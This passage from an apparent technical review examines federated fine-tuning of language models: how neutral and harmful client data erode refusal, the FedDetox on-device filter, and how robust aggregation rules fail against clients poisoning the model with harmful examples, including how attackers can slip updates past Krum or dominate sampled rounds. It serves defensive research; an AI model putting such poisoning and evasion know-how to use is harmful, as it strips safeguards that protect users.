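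Part of their evidence is that harmful updates lie almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. That figure means little alone, because nearly all directions in a space with millions of dimensions are close to right angles with one another. Random directions in the study also had a similarity of only about 0.008. Better evidence comes from the training method that Yang and colleagues built on the idea. It penalizes movement away from the alignment direction, and when a tenth of the training data was harmful, the penalty reduced unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of task accuracy.

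With harmless data alone, the same penalty made little difference because the rate of unsafe answers was already low, at 2.4% without it and 1.6% with it. Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far training shifted each model's internal representation of harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, English training caused the largest shift, yet the English-trained models often stayed closest to their original compliance rates. This counts against the simple theory that larger shifts make models less safe, and if drift is the cause, its direction must matter more than its size.

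Finally, the damage may come from poor training settings. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness rose as the learning rate increased above 0.00005, then levelled off. It was highest when the model processed 10 to 20 examples before each adjustment (the batch size). The experiments used harmless examples selected for the damage they cause, so these thresholds may not hold for ordinary data.

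*DataRx* (2026) also finds that the learning rate matters, but reports that a Mistral model with weak initial safety training lost much of its safety even at a cautious 0.00002. Higher rates generally gave better accuracy on the new task, so a client that lowers the rate to protect refusal may lose some of that accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues similarly found that weaker LoRA scaling reduced the change in Gemma-3-1B but did not prevent it.

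Of these explanations, the habit of complying has the best-controlled experimental support, because Wang and colleagues changed only the requests. Training settings seem to determine the size of the effect, and smaller changes are enough to undermine refusal in a model with weak safety training. Forgetting and drift describe changes to the parameters, and both could occur while a model learns to comply.

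### What federated experiments show about neutral data

Testing whether honest clients erode refusal requires a model that already refuses, clients with only neutral data and a measurement before and after training. Three federated studies have runs without attackers, but none of them reports all of this in figures:

| Study | Starting model | Did it already refuse? | Comparison without attackers | Result |
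|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Llama2-7B, pre-trained only | Rarely | All chat data, or half chat and half coding | MD-Judge 66.15 or 42.12 |
| *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* | Llama2-7B, pre-trained only | Rarely | With or without 3% safety examples | MD-Judge 95 or 38.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Four chat models | Yes, attack success below 4% | Before and after training | Plotted as curves, without figures in the text |

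In Ye and colleagues' coding experiment, the Rule score fell from 82.88 to 60.00, which means that the model answered another 119 of AdvBench's 520 requests without using a refusal phrase. The MD-Judge score also fell, and the reward model's score dropped from −1.72 to −2.15. General helpfulness hardly changed.

Llama2-7B had to learn refusal from the chat logs, so these figures reflect weaker learning rather than erosion. A client processes 160 examples in each round it joins, whatever they contain, so the programming exercises replaced about half the conversations the model would have seen. The model saw roughly half as many refusals and learned less from them. The programming exercises may also have worked against refusal, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the missing conversations.

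The choice of chat data made a similar difference on MD-Judge. The WildChat model, trained without programming exercises, scored almost as low on that measure as the coding run, though its Rule score stayed much higher. If a federation relies on its clients to teach refusal, the model's safety therefore depends on what their data happens to contain.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* reports a simpler comparison, in which all ten clients took part in each of 30 training rounds. Leaving out the safety examples, which made up 3% of the data, lowered the final MD-Judge score from 95 to 38.5, while helpfulness was almost unchanged (4.23 and 4.24 on MT-1). Since the starting model was again a pre-trained Llama2-7B, the low score reflects a lack of refusal training and isn't evidence that neutral examples weakened existing refusal.

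Li and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the test needed, because their models already refused harmful requests and their honest clients held only neutral data. The study includes runs with no malicious clients. Li and colleagues write that attack success rose substantially during training, "especially in scenarios involving malicious clients". This suggests some increase without malicious clients, but they don't report how much.

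Other figures from the same study suggest that the increase was small for at least one model. In two runs with Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, the server's filters evidently kept the three attackers from influencing the result. After 20 rounds of medical training, attack success on AdvBench was 1.0% in one run and 0.0% in the other, compared with 1.3% before training. Accuracy on the medical questions had risen from 56.9% to nearly 64%, so the honest clients' updates were affecting the model. In a similar run with mathematics problems, attack success was 3.0%.

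Those runs used a learning rate of 0.001, twenty times the level above which *Benign Samples Matter!* found increasing harm. A high rate was evidently not enough to destroy refusal when the honest data was this narrow. That fits Wang and colleagues' account, since a chat model has little reason to refuse an exam question or an algebra problem. But this evidence is indirect. It comes from one model, in runs that included attackers, and doesn't cover broader data such as general instructions or workplace messages.

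The result was similar in Li and colleagues' experiment where the attackers left partway through. The honest clients who kept training didn't repair the damage, but they didn't noticeably add to it either.

Averaging could in principle strengthen the effect of neutral data if small shifts toward compliance accumulate across clients, as Zhao and colleagues described for hidden triggers. Whether this happens is unclear, because none of the three studies compares federated training with ordinary training on the same neutral data.

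### Harmful examples that nobody noticed

Private data usually contains some unsafe material. A developer's files may include exploit code written to reproduce a bug, and a person's messages may include threats or abuse. In federated learning, nobody can run a safety filter over all the data before training, as an organization could with pooled data, and each client may not know what its own share contains. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the result "unintended data poisoning" in *FedDetox*.

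Yang and colleagues' experiments with a single trainer give an idea of how little harmful data it takes. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples and varied the share that was harmful:

| Harmful share of the data (%) | Unsafe answers after training (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 17.6 |
| 15 | 24.4 |
| 20 | 46.8 |

Fifty harmful examples mixed with 950 harmless ones made the model respond unsafely to about one in six requests. The harmless examples reduced the effect of the harmful ones but did not eliminate it.

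Spreading the harmful examples among many clients would not necessarily help. In the toy formula from the previous section, p = R / (R + H), the probability of refusing depends only on the total numbers of refusal examples (R) and harmful examples (H) across all clients. Suppose each of ten honest clients has 500 examples, of which 15 are refusals and 25 are harmful. The federation then has 150 refusal examples and 250 harmful ones, and the probability of refusing tends toward 38%, although only 5% of each client's data is harmful.

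### How FedDetox cleans data on the device

An honest client has no reason to resist having its data checked, provided the data stays private. FedDetox therefore puts the safety filter on the client's own device. The method works as follows:

1. Before federated training begins, the server trains a small classifier to recognize unsafe prompts by imitating Llama Guard 3-8B, a language model built to detect unsafe content.
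2. The server sends the classifier to every client.
3. Each client runs its prompts through the classifier. If the estimated probability that a prompt is unsafe exceeds a set threshold, the client flags that example.
4. The client replaces the answer in each flagged example with a standard refusal, and keeps the old answer as an example of what not to say.
5. The client trains its LoRA adapter on the cleaned data and sends the update to the server, which combines the updates with FedAvg as usual.

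Llama Guard 3-8B has 8 billion parameters, too many for a phone to run beside the model it is training. The small classifier is based on MobileBERT and has 25 million, about 320 times fewer. Zhu and colleagues trained it on more than 14,000 examples, of which 60% were harmless, through a process called knowledge distillation. The small model learns from the large model's probabilities as well as from the correct labels:

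L = αT² × (difference from the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − α) × (error on the true labels)

The weight α balances the two parts. The temperature T softens the probabilities so that the small model learns how confident the teacher was about each prompt. The true labels matter because Llama Guard misses some unsafe prompts, which Zhu and colleagues label as unsafe directly.

Step 4 depends on a kind of training different from the instruction tuning in the other studies. FedDetox uses direct preference optimization (DPO), in which each training example contains a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. The loss for one example is

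L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability for a frozen reference copy, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may depart from the copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely, or the rejected one less likely, than in the copy.

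In the flatmate example from the first section, the preferred answer in a tainted pair explains how to get into the phone. FedDetox makes a standard refusal the preferred answer and moves the instructions to the rejected side. The pair then trains the model to refuse instead of comply, and the client never has to show it to anyone.

### How well the cleaning worked

Zhu and colleagues tested FedDetox on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model that already refused most direct harmful requests. They simulated ten clients, two of which trained in each of 100 rounds, and used about 16,000 prompts in total. The harmful share was 40%. The table compares the original model with one trained on the tainted data and one trained with FedDetox:

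| Measure | Original (%) | Tainted data (%) | FedDetox (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, attack success | 10.8 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| TAP, attack success | 67.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 |
| DAN, attack success | 83.56 | 78.51 | 74.80 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests answered | 24.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| XSTest, safe requests answered | 92.8 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.9 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

On AdvBench, tainted data nearly tripled the attack success rate, and FedDetox undid 84% of the increase. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous, the FedDetox model answered almost as few unsafe requests as the original model and slightly more safe ones. Its better safety scores therefore did not come from refusing everything that sounded dangerous.

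The jailbreak results are less clear. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusals. TAP repeatedly revises that text, and its results follow the same pattern as AdvBench. On DAN, a fixed set of 1,405 jailbreak prompts, the model trained on tainted data failed 5 percentage points less often than the original. The original already failed on 84% of these prompts, which left little room for tainted data to make it worse. The FedDetox model had the lowest failure rate, but it failed on three-quarters of the prompts, so it is still easy to misuse.

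TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods. A model that Zhu and colleagues trained on harmless data alone scored 45.8. Training on the tainted data lowered that score by about 12 points, and FedDetox recovered only 5 of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that toxic data often contains false or deceptive statements. General knowledge and mathematics scores fell less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 56.8 after harmless training, 53.5 after tainted training and 55.4 with FedDetox.

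Replacing the flagged answers worked much better than deleting the flagged examples. Deletion left AdvBench attack success at 25.6%, undoing only about a quarter of the damage. Zhu and colleagues argue that deletion falls short because the model no longer trains on harmful answers but never learns what to refuse.

The classifier's mistakes may be just as important. It uses only the prompt, so it can miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, and the paper doesn't report its accuracy. Suppose it catches 800 of 1,000 harmful examples and the rest of the data contains no refusals. Deleting the 800 leaves 200 harmful examples and no refusals, so by the toy formula the probability of refusing tends toward zero. If the 800 are replaced with refusals instead, the probability tends toward 80%. The formula describes ordinary instruction tuning and fits preference training only loosely,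 but it shows how replacement can compensate for an imperfect filter.

Another experiment used the pre-trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacks the Instruct version's safety training. Its attack success rate on AdvBench was 62.8% before training, 58.7% after tainted training and 15.8% with FedDetox. Training on the harmless preference data alone gave a result close to FedDetox's, so honest clients with harmless data made this model much safer. The preferred answers may have included some refusals or a generally cautious tone, in which case the clients' data again taught refusal. This result also makes it more likely that deletion did poorly because harmful examples were missed than because the harmless data did damage, although the two experiments started from different models.

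How far these results apply to real clients is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues chose the 40% harmful share, and an ordinary user's data may contain far less. They also made some of the harmful examples by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in an existing safety dataset. Training on such a pair raises the probability of the harmful answer and directly lowers that of the safer one, whereas instruction tuning on the harmful answer would only raise its probability. A careless user might keep a harmful conversation, but would be unlikely to label safe answers as worse so consistently.

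FedDetox also does not solve the problem of neutral data. Llama Guard flagged none of the harmless examples that Wang and colleagues used to weaken refusal, and FedDetox's classifier, which is trained to imitate Llama Guard, would presumably pass them too. DataShield scores examples by their effect on the model, which could catch some of them. A client could run such a check on its own device, but it would have to use the model it is training instead of a classifier with 25 million parameters. The server can also retrain the combined model for safety afterwards, whatever caused the loss of safety.

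The cleaning works only if the client does it, and the server cannot see whether the client ran the classifier or acted on its warnings. A malicious client can skip the filter and train on its harmful examples, leaving the server only the updates to inspect.

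## Robust aggregation rules and how they performed

A server that sees only updates can replace FedAvg with a robust aggregation rule, which drops or down-weights updates that look statistically unusual. Researchers designed many of these rules for "Byzantine" clients, which may send the server any values, through malice or a fault. Three studies have tested eleven such rules against clients that train on harmful examples. The rules failed in most runs, but some did better than the studies' own summaries suggest. Two of the studies used a set-up in which even an ideal rule would have let many harmful updates through.

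### Medians and trimmed means

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no weighted average can withstand even one Byzantine client. If that client knows the other updates, it can choose an update that sets the average to any value. FedAvg is a weighted average, so it has this weakness.

The simplest replacements work on one parameter at a time. Suppose K clients send the updates Δ₁ to Δ_K. The coordinate-wise median changes each parameter j by the middle one of the K proposed values:

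gⱼ = median(Δ₁ⱼ, Δ₂ⱼ, …, Δ_Kⱼ)

The trimmed mean discards a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest:

gⱼ = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)K)

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed both rules on two assumptions: fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and all the honest data come from the same distribution. Their results limit the attackers' influence but don't remove it. If each client has N examples and a share α of the clients is malicious, then for one standard class of problems no rule can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

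α/√N + 1/√(NK)

As more clients join, the second term shrinks, but the first, which the attackers cause, does not as long as their share stays the same.

The geometric median treats each update as one point in a space with as many dimensions as there are trained parameters. It picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

g = the point z that minimizes Σₖ ‖z − Δₖ‖

Here ‖ ‖ denotes Euclidean distance. Every update pulls on the geometric median with the same force, whereas more distant updates pull harder on an average, so an attacker gains little against the median by sending enormous values.

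### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one client's update and discards the others. The server first decides how many attackers, f, it wants to withstand. It then gives each update a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the K − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ

The update with the lowest score becomes the new global update. Because the sum leaves out the most distant updates, attackers can't distort the scores by sending extreme values.

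Take five clients who each propose a change to a single parameter, with f = 1. Each score then covers the 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest values:

| Client | Proposed change | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 |
| C | 1.3 | 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10 |
| D | 1.7 | 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 |
| E (malicious) | 9.0 | 7.3² + 7.7² = 112.58 |

Plain averaging gives 2.84, higher than any honest client's value. The three robust rules neutralize the attacker. The median is 1.3, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end gives 1.4, and Krum selects client B's 1.2.

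If client E sends 1.25 instead, its score falls to 0.005, the lowest of the five, and Krum selects the malicious update. Krum scores updates only by their distances from one another, so it offers no protection against a harmful update that lies among the honest ones.

Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, so it discards less of the honest clients' work than Krum does. Blanchard and colleagues proposed running Krum repeatedly and removing the selected update from the pool each time. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyzes a simpler version, which scores the updates once and averages those with the lowest scores. In the first example, the three lowest-scoring updates are A, B and C, and their average is about 1.17.

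Krum's original guarantee has three conditions. There must be more than 2f + 2 updates, where f is the number of attackers, so withstanding one attacker takes at least five updates. The honest updates must be independent estimates of the same underlying gradient, as if every client drew its examples from one common pool. These estimates must also be accurate enough. With 15 clients and three attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires their typical error to be less than about an eighth of the true gradient's length. Differences in clients' private data can easily violate the last two conditions, even when no client is malicious.

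### Rules based on direction and similarity

DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, comes from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, who built it to resist model poisoning. It looks for the direction v along which the updates differ most from one another and measures how far each update lies from the average, μ, in that direction:

s(i) = ((Δᵢ − μ) · v)²

Under DnC, the server scores the clients' updates, removes those with the highest scores, and averages the rest. It works on random samples of the parameters to save computation. DnC will find the attackers if they are the main source of variation among the updates. If honest clients differ more among themselves, it may remove honest clients instead.

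FoolsGold starts from nearly the opposite idea to Krum. It treats close similarity as a warning sign, because attackers with a common goal may send updates that point the same way. The server adds up each client's past updates into a history Hᵢ and, before some rescaling, gives the client a weight of about

1 − (highest cosine similarity between Hᵢ and any other client's history)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two histories that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The method depends on honest clients being more varied than attackers, so it can penalize honest clients who hold similar data.

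Residual reweighting handles one parameter at a time. It sorts the clients' values, fits a straight line through them and reduces the weight of clients whose values lie far from the line. *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting* uses repeated median regression to fit the line, which a few extreme values can't shift much.

ClippedClustering first shortens any update that is longer than the median length of past updates. It then sorts the updates into two groups by direction and averages the larger group. This works if honest clients are in the majority and their updates resemble one another more than they resemble the attackers'.

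FLAME groups updates by direction and limits their length, then adds a little random noise. LASA sets the smallest entries in each update to zero, then filters what remains layer by layer, using the size and sign of the values.

Several of these rules require the server to estimate the number of attackers in advance, which Ye and colleagues consider unrealistic. Many were also designed for a different kind of attack. *FedSecurity* (2023), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, lists Krum as a defense against model poisoning, and FoolsGold and residual reweighting as defenses against backdoors, or hidden triggers. A client that trains normally on harmful examples doesn't need to send extreme values.

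### Six rules on Llama2-7B

Ye and colleagues tested six rules in their main experiments. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and three clients were drawn each round. The table shows the share of answers that MD-Judge rated safe. Each column heading names the honest clients' data first, then the malicious clients'.

| Aggregation | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails (%) | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen (%) | WildChat, BeaverTails (%) | WildChat, MaliciousGen (%) |
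|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 66.15 | 66.15 | 43.27 | 43.27 |
| FedAvg | 25.96 | 11.35 | 12.31 | 5.78 |
| Median | 23.85 | 13.65 | 10.58 | 10.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 9.62 | 14.04 | 5.96 |
| Krum | 27.88 | 16.73 | 9.42 | 7.89 |
| DnC | 25.38 | 12.12 | 7.12 | 9.04 |
| FoolsGold | 25.00 | 12.12 | 10.96 | 6.35 |
| Residual reweighting | 23.65 | 10.19 | 10.77 | 6.15 |

With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, all six rules scored about 24% to 28%, close to FedAvg's 26% and far below the 66% without an attack. Across the four settings, the rules beat FedAvg in 13 of 24 comparisons, roughly what chance would produce, and no rule beat it in all four.

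The small gains mean little because scores also vary without attackers. When Ye and colleagues applied the same rules to ten honest clients with WildChat data, MD-Judge scores ranged from 40.00 to 46.15. A five-point difference between two rules is therefore weak evidence that either is filtering out harm. These runs also suggest that using a rule when nobody is attacking does little harm, since safety and helpfulness stayed near FedAvg's levels.

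Krum and DnC do better on Rule, which searches answers for refusal phrases. Both beat FedAvg in all four settings, by 1 to 15 points. The largest gap was with WildChat and MaliciousGen, where DnC scored 45.58 and FedAvg scored 30.58. But MD-Judge rated only 9% of that DnC model's answers as safe, so many of the extra refusal phrases must have been in answers that MD-Judge classified as unsafe.

Other settings gave similar results. When half of each honest client's data was programming exercises, Krum and DnC raised the MD-Judge score under attack from 7.50 to about 12, compared with 42.12 without an attack. On Mistral-7B, Krum raised the Rule score under attack from 45.77 to 54.04 and DnC raised it to 51.15, compared with 89.81 without an attack.

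### The claim of "at most 4%"

In their abstract, Ye and colleagues state that existing defenses improve safety by at most 4 percentage points. Their own tables contain larger gains on both percentage measures. The next table lists the best result from any of the tested rules, compared with FedAvg under the same attack:

| Setting | Largest gain on MD-Judge | Largest gain on Rule |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 1.92 (Krum) | 6.15 (DnC) |
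| LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 5.38 (Krum) | 7.11 (Krum) |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 1.73 (trimmed mean) | 2.70 (median, trimmed mean) |
| WildChat, MaliciousGen | 4.41 (median) | 15.00 (DnC) |
| 100 clients, 30 malicious | 5.77 (DnC) | 9.23 (DnC) |
| WildChat, BeaverTails, two of ten malicious | not reported | 20.58 (DnC) |

The run with two malicious clients contradicts the claim most clearly. FedAvg's score on Rule fell from 79.04 without an attack to 36.15 with one, while Krum scored 53.08 under attack and DnC 56.73. DnC therefore recovered nearly half of the loss and Krum about two-fifths. The first version of Ye and colleagues' paper, from June 2024, did not vary the share of malicious clients, so the abstract's figure may predate this result. That doesn't explain the other discrepancies, because the first version already included the four main settings.

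The aggregation rules barely helped when 30% of clients were malicious. On MD-Judge, none recovered more than about 13% of the safety lost to the attack. The rules may have helped substantially when 20% of clients were malicious, but this is less clear because the runs with shares other than 30% have only scores from the Rule metric, which elsewhere made Krum and DnC look better than MD-Judge did.

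### Seven rules on two newer models

Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, again with three malicious clients among ten and three drawn per round. They replaced Krum with Multi-Krum, left out the median, and added FLAME and LASA. The table gives MD-Judge scores for the runs in which honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat. Its third row shows FedAvg with two malicious clients, for comparison.

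| Aggregation | Llama3.1, BeaverTails (%) | Llama3.1, MaliciousGen (%) | Qwen2.5, BeaverTails (%) | Qwen2.5, MaliciousGen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 75.77 | 75.77 | 96.15 | 96.73 |
| FedAvg | 14.81 | 12.31 | 44.23 | 31.35 |
| FedAvg, two malicious clients | 20.77 | 15.96 | 66.92 | 49.81 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.58 | 15.38 | 59.04 | 60.58 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.35 | 10.58 | 43.46 | 48.85 |
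| FoolsGold | 18.08 | 12.31 | 60.96 | 23.85 |
| Residual reweighting | 12.12 | 10.77 | 45.00 | 30.77 |
| DnC | 16.92 | 14.81 | 67.12 | 63.27 |
| FLAME | 18.46 | 14.81 | 61.15 | 69.23 |
| LASA | 16.73 | 13.27 | 49.81 | 50.77 |

On Llama3.1-8B, none of the seven rules brought the safety score close to its level without an attack. The best rule raised the score by less than 6 points, after the attack had lowered it by 61. With WildChat and BeaverTails, all seven scored slightly below FedAvg, which scored only 7.88.

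On Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, Multi-Krum, DnC and FLAME raised the MD-Judge score in every combination of datasets, by between 15 and 38 points. FLAME's best result recovered more than half of the lost score. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, DnC scored higher than two of the three versions of Tao and colleagues' own defense. The trimmed mean and residual reweighting had much less effect. FoolsGold helped considerably against BeaverTails clients but lowered the score against MaliciousGen clients in the LMSYS-Chat runs.

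Tao and colleagues conclude that traditional statistical defenses fail when clients train only a small share of the parameters. That conclusion is too simple, because a rule can double the share of safe answers. Their main comparison also covers only Llama3.1-8B, with the Qwen scores in an appendix. Those scores don't show that the rules are adequate, since even the best left about three in ten answers unsafe, compared with about three in a hundred without an attack. Some of the protection also reduced helpfulness. In the BeaverTails run in the table, MT-1 fell from 5.15 with FedAvg to 4.58 with DnC and 4.45 with FLAME, though it didn't fall with Multi-Krum.

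### How drawing three clients limits the rules

All the rules above except FoolsGold rely on most of the updates the server receives being honest, or at least on the attackers' updates being the outliers. Having seven honest clients out of ten doesn't guarantee this when the server draws only three per round. The three malicious clients hold a majority in 22 of the 120 possible draws, or about 18 of the 100 training rounds. In those rounds, a rule that favors the majority favors the attackers and may give them more influence than FedAvg would.

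Consider an ideal rule that removes the attacker whenever two honest clients are present but follows the attackers when they are in the majority. Under FedAvg, three malicious clients supply 30% of the combined update on average. Under the ideal rule, they still supply 18%. The next table compares these shares with Ye and colleagues' Rule scores for WildChat and BeaverTails:

| Malicious clients of ten | Attackers' share under FedAvg (%) | Attackers' share under an ideal rule (%) | FedAvg, Rule | Krum, Rule | DnC, Rule |
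|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 54.81 | 47.69 | 47.88 |
| 2 | 20 | 7 | 36.15 | 53.08 | 56.73 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 38.65 | 40.00 | 41.15 |
| 4 | 40 | 33 | 34.04 | 36.92 | 34.23 |

With three attackers, an ideal rule would leave them almost as much influence as two attackers have under FedAvg. FedAvg scored 36.15 with two attackers, so an ideal rule might have done no better against three than the 40 or 41 that Krum and DnC achieved. With two attackers, an ideal rule would reduce their share to 7%, and Krum and DnC scored about as well as FedAvg did with one attacker. This comparison is rough because a few rounds that attackers control completely may not have the same effect as a small harmful contribution in every round.

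The same reasoning suggests a different reading of Tao and colleagues' results. On Qwen2.5-7B, DnC with three attackers scored at least as high as FedAvg with two in all four dataset combinations, so it may have done about as well as the sampling allowed. On Llama3.1-8B, Multi-Krum's two scores in the table are also nearly equal to FedAvg's with two attackers. Two attackers were enough to lower that model's score to about 20%, so a rule could have worked well in most rounds and still appeared to fail. Tao and colleagues recognized that attackers can dominate a draw, and their own defense, unlike the seven rules they compared it with, skips rounds in which most updates look malicious.

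The single-attacker run is the best evidence that sampling does not explain all of the poor results. One attacker can never have a majority among three clients, so an ideal rule would have brought the score back to nearly 80. Krum and DnC instead scored about 48, some 7 points below FedAvg. Ye and colleagues say that both rules' scores tend to fall as the share of attackers grows, but each scored higher with two attackers than with one. They report one score per setting and not how much scores vary between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell which of these results is misleading.

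Three updates are also too few for some of the rules to work as designed. Krum needs more than 2f + 2 updates to withstand f attackers, so its guarantee never applies to three. With K = 3 and f = 1, each score is a sum over 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbors, so every update scores zero. Blanchard and colleagues break ties by choosing the client with the lowest identification number, regardless of whether its update is safe. A usable version for three clients must therefore depart from the original definition, and Ye and colleagues don't explain how theirs does.

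Later work relaxes the condition. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* study a version of Krum that leaves out f distant updates instead of f + 1. The second paper proves a guarantee for this version whenever fewer than half of the updates are malicious, which includes one attacker among three. The guarantee is loose in that case, because the formula in *Fixing by Mixing* allows the selected update to be up to 1.7 times as far from the honest average as the two honest updates are from each other. A malicious update within that distance could be selected without violating the guarantee.

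The trimmed mean has a similar problem with only three updates. Dropping one value from each end leaves the median, and dropping none gives the plain average. Testing the trimmed mean separately from the median therefore adds little.

Ye and colleagues might have avoided these difficulties in their larger federations, but they don't state how many clients the server drew per round. On MD-Judge, Krum scored slightly below FedAvg with 50 clients (10.77 against 11.35) and above it with 100 (14.04 against 9.42).

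### Four rules with every client in every round

Li and colleagues avoided the sampling problem because all 15 of their clients took part in every round. Twelve were honest and three were malicious, so attackers never held a majority. The study tested four rules on Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, which complied with 1.3% of harmful requests before training. The table gives attack success rates (lower is better) after 20 rounds, with AdvBench first and JailbreakBench second.

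| Aggregation | Medical questions (%) | Mathematics problems (%) | Six honest clients with each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.5 / 86.0 | 49.5 / 36.1 | 77.5 / 77.4 |
| Median | 84.5 / 82.7 | 40.5 / 30.7 | 80.0 / 81.8 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 / 77.4 | 46.5 / 31.7 | 76.0 / 72.4 |
| DnC | 1.0 / 1.2 | 85.5 / 85.4 | 82.5 / 87.7 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 / 1.9 | 3.0 / 3.5 | 81.0 / 88.3 |

When every honest client had medical questions, DnC and ClippedClustering kept attack success below 2% on both tests, and accuracy was less than a point lower than with FedAvg. This is the clearest evidence in any of the three studies that a statistical rule can block harmful updates.

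The median and the geometric median gave almost no protection in the same run. Neither sampling nor a shortage of updates explains this, since 80% of the updates in every round were honest and the server had far more than three to compare.

ClippedClustering also worked when the model was trained on mathematics problems, with a score of 3.0% on AdvBench, and it prevented most of the damage to the model's other skills. Accuracy on medical questions fell from 56.9% to 26.2% with FedAvg but only to 53.0% with ClippedClustering, so the malicious updates probably caused most of the loss under FedAvg, rather than the mathematics training.

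DnC failed on the mathematics data, with an attack success rate of 85.5% compared with 49.5% for FedAvg. It may have removed honest clients, but dropping three honest updates and keeping the three malicious ones would have raised the attackers' share of the average only from 20% to 25%, which seems too small an increase to explain the whole difference. The DnC model also kept more general ability than the FedAvg model, with 42.4% accuracy on medical questions, so it may have been better able to give a harmful answer that the judge would recognize.

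In their abstract, Li and colleagues attribute the failure of the more advanced rules to highly varied data across clients. That could explain the mixed runs, but not why DnC failed with mathematics, where all the honest clients drew on the same dataset. DnC's success with medical questions therefore doesn't show that it would work for another subject.

Every rule failed when half of the honest clients had medical questions and half had mathematics problems. Attack success was at least 76% on AdvBench and 72% on JailbreakBench, and ClippedClustering did worse than FedAvg on both. ClippedClustering splits clients into two groups, which is a poor fit for a federation with three kinds of client. If the main division is between medicine and mathematics, the three attackers can be grouped with the six honest clients from either subject, making that group the larger one. ClippedClustering then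 keeps the attackers and discards the other six honest clients.

DnC's accuracy scores suggest that it also removed the wrong clients. Its model answered 52.0% of medical questions correctly, fewer than before training, but its mathematics score rose to 83.2%. A model trained mainly on updates from the mathematics clients and the attackers might show this pattern, though Li and colleagues don't report which clients DnC removed.

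Many plausible federations are more like the mixed run than the single-subject runs. Hospitals with different specialties, or companies in different industries, would join a federation partly because their data differ. Their data might still differ less than medical exams and mathematics problems do. Li and colleagues tested only the two extremes, so it remains unknown how much variety among honest clients ClippedClustering can tolerate.

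## Why harmful updates look statistically normal

Ye and colleagues argue that robust aggregation rules fail because honest and malicious clients both aim to teach the model to give direct, detailed answers, so their updates should look alike. The mixed runs by Li and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that updates from honest clients with different data may differ from one another as much as they differ from the attackers' updates. Both explanations concern rules that compare updates with one another, so a test that looks for something specific in an update could still succeed.

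### The shared-objective argument

Ye and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. Honest clients train the model to answer requests directly and in detail.
2. Malicious clients train it to do the same, but for harmful requests.
3. Because the objectives are similar, the updates are similar.
4. A rule that compares updates therefore can't tell malicious clients from honest ones.

Harmful updates look statistically normal partly because harmful training examples resemble harmless ones in form. For example, one request asks for help making a sandwich and another asks for help making a bomb. In the training data, both answers open with "Certainly!" and then list the steps. The harmful examples are also fluent, so they don't teach the model to write badly.

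The argument that harmful updates look normal is strongest when honest clients hold only neutral examples, because training on refusals pushes the model in the opposite direction from training on the attackers' data. The chat logs in Ye and colleagues' experiments contain some refusals, but perhaps too few to make honest updates noticeably different from the attackers' updates. In principle, more refusal examples would also make attackers easier to detect.

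### The contrast with label flipping

Ye and colleagues contrast their attack with label flipping, an older attack on image classifiers. The attacker relabels its pictures of cats as dogs, for example, and then trains normally. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, worked out how this changes an update. A classifier gives each class i a probability pᵢ, and the label yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The error at the output for class i is

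δᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

Training then adjusts the parameters connected to that output in proportion to the error. Suppose the model sees a cat and gives these probabilities:

| Class | Probability | Error if the label is "cat" | Error if the label is "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Dog | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Other | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

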